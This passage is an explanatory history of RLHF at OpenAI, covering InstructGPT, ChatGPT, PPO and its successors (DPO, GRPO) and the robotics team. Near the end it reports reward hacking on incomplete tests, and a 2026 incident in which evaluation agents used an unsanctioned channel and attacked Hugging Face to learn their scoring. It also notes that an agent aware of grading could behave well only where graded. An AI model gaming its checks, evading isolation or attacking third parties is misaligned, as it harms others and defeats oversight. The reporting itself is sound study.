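The InstructGPT paper marks nine of its 20 authors as primary: Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang, Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin, Paul Christiano, and the alignment team's two leaders, Leike and Lowe.

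Schulman, who was not one of the nine, helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and training details. The acknowledgments also list Greg Brockman, Brooke Chan, Christopher Hesse and Michael Petrov, who were all authors on the Dota paper, among those who contributed to the infrastructure for training and deploying OpenAI's models. The people who had worked on games thus mostly helped with infrastructure, while the alignment team decided what to train and how to collect the human judgments.

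Peter Welinder and Fraser Kelton, who worked on OpenAI's products, also co-wrote the paper. It does not describe their individual contributions, but the research depended on OpenAI's API. Labelers got ideas for prompts from the API's waiting list, and every prompt used in the PPO stage came from the Playground. Customers had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year when OpenAI made them the default on its API in January 2022.

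Many of those customers, however, were using models trained without PPO. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained several of the InstructGPT models on its API, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, by a simpler method, fine-tuning them on human-written answers and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Only a later model, text-davinci-003, used PPO. InstructGPT's early popularity with customers is therefore not evidence for PPO in particular, although the research results do show what PPO added in OpenAI's tests.

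### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues avoided claiming that they had aligned the model with "human values". They listed the people whose preferences had actually shaped it.

The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22 percent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 percent as Bangladeshi and 17 percent as American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Usually only one person judged each set of answers, so the team could not tell which questions divided the labelers. The second group of labelers came from the same two hiring companies, so the test with them does not show whether other people would agree.

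The researchers had at least as much influence, because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Schulman told TalkRL that a pretrained model can imitate many styles found on the internet, and that feedback narrows them down to whatever counts as best under the instructions, which might be safe, uncontroversial and "a bit corporate".

During InstructGPT's training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests they reversed the order, because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The model's behavior reflected the training instructions. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The team planned to train later models to refuse some requests, but warned that these models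 might then refuse harmless ones too.

Customers shaped the model through the prompts they sent. They were an unusual group, because OpenAI had chosen most of them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of its product's users. A company might want a model that keeps users on its site as long as possible, which the users may not want. Labelers saw only the prompt and could not know how anyone would use the answer.

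Ouyang and colleagues argued that collecting opinions from more people would not be enough, because no single model can satisfy everyone's preferences. They suggested giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text affects that group, instead of averaging everyone's preferences. They also suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values. But a model adapted to one group could still affect everyone else, and someone would have to decide which groups to include.

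## What became of the people, the algorithm and the robots, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, ten months after it made InstructGPT the default on its API. ChatGPT made RLHF famous. It grew out of WebGPT, a question-answering project that John Schulman had helped lead, rather than starting as a new version of InstructGPT.

### ChatGPT

Manke credits ChatGPT to OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, which Schulman led. Schulman described ChatGPT's origins to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview. After the first WebGPT, the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation, because people often want to ask follow-up questions and the system sometimes needs to ask what they meant. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022 and turned out to be good at helping with code. The team included web browsing at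 first but later emphasized it less because the model already knew so much.

OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort that year was on instruction-following models, because customers were using them. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first fine-tuned versions were made with the instruction-following team's methods. These versions gave occasionally amazing and sometimes unhinged answers. For a while people at OpenAI forgot about chat, but Schulman's team kept working on it and eventually combined the chat data with the instruction data.

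Chat also made the labelers' job clearer. Schulman said that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task, both for the model and for the person writing examples. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the labelers' examples gave the model a more coherent personality. Small amounts of data could then fix quite general faults. Early versions produced false claims of having sent emails or called an Uber for the user. About 30 examples of replies explaining that the model couldn't do such things were enough to correct this, and the correction also applied to other abilities it didn't have.

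Patel asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT. Schulman thought that anyone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but that they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and the model trained on the edits. He thought training it once on human-written examples would not have been enough, because a model can't imitate them perfectly. His alternative only "looks a bit more like RL", whereas OpenAI used actual reinforcement learning. This fits the history of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI also trained on human judgments of the model's own writing, without PPO, and which customers used widely.

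In late 2025 Schulman went further, saying that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay. He pointed to nanoGPT, a program for training GPT models that one person wrote. GPT-3's pretraining took almost five times as much computing as OpenAI Five had used by April 2019, so a small team would have had to know in advance how to get far more out of a smaller model. If Schulman is right, OpenAI did not need a better reinforcement learning algorithm to get there sooner, because PPO had been available since 2017.

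### Where the researchers went

Several people from the Dota and robotics projects became leaders of OpenAI's work on language models. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list Jakub Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining, Szymon Sidor as vice lead for optimization and Christopher Berner as supercomputing lead. All three had worked on OpenAI Five. Wojciech Zaremba, formerly head of robotics, managed the training data team. In May 2024 Pachocki succeeded Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist.

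That September OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Its credits list Pachocki, Sidor, Zaremba and Jerry Tworek, from the Rubik's Cube project, among its leaders. Many members of the robotics team had moved to Codex, which learned by predicting text, when the team closed, and some of them returned to reinforcement learning with o1.

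Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that predicting text was not enough. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers if they have time to work it out, but not immediately. The text available for pretraining mostly contains finished answers, because people don't usually write down their thoughts. A model has to discover useful chains of thought for itself. OpenAI wanted o1 to use tools such as a web browser while reasoning, but this was hard to build and only arrived with o3 in April 2025.

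Ashvin Nair made a similar move. Nair worked on robotics at Berkeley and, in 2017, at OpenAI, then rejoined OpenAI before ChatGPT's release and worked on code generation and tool use. Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports that people at OpenAI were convinced that reinforcement learning was the path to AGI, and that this conviction led to o1 and o3.

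Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed there about six months. By September 2026 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a company started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Lilian Weng, who had worked on both robot hand papers, returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in July 2026 to work on AI that improves itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*.

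### Was PPO needed?

Around 2020, PPO was the natural choice. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, calls it by far the most developed and best understood reinforcement learning algorithm of the period, and says that outside language it performed far better than simpler methods. But PPO for human feedback needs a lot of memory because it keeps four networks loaded: the policy, the fixed original model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, they take up about 56 gigabytes before training begins.

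Researchers have since found three main ways to do without some of this:

| Method | Policy | Original model | Reward model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct preference optimization | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes | Optional | Yes, or an answer checker | No |

REINFORCE, from 1992, is essentially the rule from the two-button game. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to language models by treating a whole answer as one action. In their preferred version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the others. This average replaces the value function. If four answers score 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the first has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.47 = +0.33 and the second 0.3 − 0.63 = −0.33.

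Ahmadian and colleagues found that basic policy gradient training beat PPO with every combination of model and dataset they tried, by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. The datasets included OpenAI's collection of Reddit summaries. They also found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference. They argued that PPO guards against large, destructive updates, which are a danger when a network starts with random weights. A pretrained model already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less erratic.

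Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning altogether. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, in which each text's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β). Solving it for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

As before, π is the policy, ρ is the original model, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The last term is impractical to calculate, but a comparison between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Substituting the rest into the usual loss for comparisons gives:

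loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_better) / ρ(y_better) ) − β · log( π(y_worse) / ρ(y_worse) ) )

Every quantity in this loss comes from the policy and the original model. A program can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without training a separate reward model or generating new answers. At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the better answer four times as likely as it was and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.59 with β = 0.1.

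On the same Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. The lead is small, and a different implementation of PPO might have matched DPO, since PPO's results depend heavily on coding details. But DPO needed almost no tuning, which made it attractive to teams without OpenAI's engineering expertise.

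Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the closest to PPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in a 2024 paper, *DeepSeekMath*. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but drops the value function. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

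DeepSeek reported that GRPO raised its model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so the result shows that training without a value function works but doesn't show whether it works better than PPO.

### What laboratories use now

Published work suggests that part of PPO has survived. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO as "now standard", while *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) calls PPO the de facto standard for RLHF. These claims can both be true if the methods have different uses. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert associates PPO with general human feedback and GRPO with reasoning. As late as September 2026, *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* said that modern training pipelines use PPO's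 clipped objective.

Researchers have mostly abandoned the value function, which Schulman's method for estimating advantages relies on. Value functions are currently unpopular, according to daily.dev's summary of his late-2025 interview.

Clipping may also have become more useful since 2024. Large systems often generate answers on one set of machines while another set updates the policy, so an answer may come from a slightly older version of the policy. The two sets can also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Schulman has said that PPO's ratio and clipping help with such problems, which the original paper did not anticipate. However, the researchers who replaced clipping with a smooth penalty report that clipping can make large training runs unstable.

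Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly which reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. When OpenAI announced o1, it credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm but did not name it. SemiAnalysis, which analyzes the AI industry, says that the version of PPO used inside the leading laboratories now differs materially from the public one. If so, public comparisons between PPO and GRPO may be a poor guide to what OpenAI would gain by switching to GRPO.

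Other companies say more about the importance of reinforcement learning than about the algorithm they use. Microsoft AI (2026) describes building its MAI-Thinking-1 model with a "hill-climbing machine", a combined process that includes reinforcement learning environments, rewards and tests. Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million practice attempts for its first open model, Inkling, and used most of its post-training computing for reinforcement learning, according to Raschka. InstructGPT trained on about 256,000 answers, less than a hundredth as many.

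### The return of the written reward function

Reinforcement learning could grow this much partly because people no longer had to judge every kind of answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a math answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the training otherwise works much like RLHF, but the reward model is optional.

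For these tasks, language models now learn under conditions much like those of OpenAI Five. A program supplies the score, and the model can practice as often as the company can afford. In 2021 OpenAI used automatic tests only to measure how well Codex wrote programs. Using such tests as the reward makes a programming exercise something like a game. An important difference is that the language model has already been trained on much of the internet before it starts practicing.

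Some techniques from the robotics years also have close counterparts in later work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes randomly changing the model's tools and their formats during training so that the model would not depend on any particular set. OpenAI had varied friction and weight for its robot hand for the same reason. Asked on Patel's podcast what technical problem might hold AI back until 2036, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, borrowed a term from robotics. Millidge suggested a lasting "sim-to-real gap", in which models master every task that people turn into a training environment but still struggle elsewhere, though Millidge thought this unlikely. Schulman agreed that it was a possible obstacle and added that models can't yet check their own work well enough.

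Written rewards also bring back the difficulty of specifying what counts as success, because they cover only what the designers thought to check, as with the robot arm that moved the table. If a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and the reward program tests it on three lists, a function that recognizes those three lists and returns the expected results earns full marks without sorting anything.

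Lambert notes that developers often reduce or remove the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, because the program has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but an incomplete set of tests also has errors that a model can exploit. Many tasks have no reliable checker, so companies still need human judgments or models trained on those judgments.

### Agents that investigate their own scoring

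In his 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman said that training with RLHF felt very safe, because the model was only trying to produce a message that people would like. He expected more trouble from long tasks involving tools, where a model might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its final result.

A case from July 2026 fits that concern. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

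The CoastRunners boat found its loophole by trial and error, without any concept of a score, whereas these agents apparently recognized that they would be graded and tried to find out how. That makes the problem harder to correct, because an agent that understands the grading can choose to behave well only where it is graded. However, the attack happened during an evaluation, so it does not prove that the agents had learned this behavior by exploiting rewards in training.

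Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks training is a large part of the problem. The worry, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

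### Robots return, and the team closes again

OpenAI began rebuilding its robotics team in 2024. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job listings for engineers who would be among the team's first members and would train models for other companies' robots. OpenAI's startup fund had already invested in the humanoid robot makers Figure and 1X, and 1X used a modified version of ChatGPT to process spoken or written commands to its Eve robots.

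OpenAI's plan to supply only the software did not last. Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 to develop its own AI, and OpenAI started work on its own humanoid. In October 2026, *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that OpenAI had hired 27 people to build robot bodies and had designed its own motor.

Weeks later, OpenAI closed the separate robotics team. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the robotics researchers joined the main research organization under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied teams moved to a division under Greg Brockman. OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference that week, but it was empty when Shao visited.

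OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its robotics work, not abandon it, and Sam Altman still aimed to demonstrate the humanoid publicly for the first time in 2027. Its researchers had expected at the start of 2026 to build on Sora, a model that generates video and so has to represent something of how objects move. They then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem."

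Cost may have been another reason. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and the company had already dropped Sora. But moving the researchers to other teams saves much less than dismissing them would, and OpenAI kept its hardware project, so cost was probably not the only reason.

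The revival partly supports Zaremba's argument that robotics had too little data in 2020, because text and images later supplied much of the general knowledge that robots had lacked. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that language models now let people describe a task to a robot easily, and that strong vision systems give it a head start on tasks in general. OpenAI spent years teaching one hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, whereas the startup Physical Intelligence can get robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and pack eggs in months.

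Even with general models, robots still need experience with real objects, because a description of how to hold an egg doesn't specify how hard a motor should grip. Researchers have so far used GPT-6 Astra directly for only some robotic tasks. OpenAI's second closure is a bet that a general model will need much less robot data than a specialized one. The demonstration planned for 2027 will be an early test.
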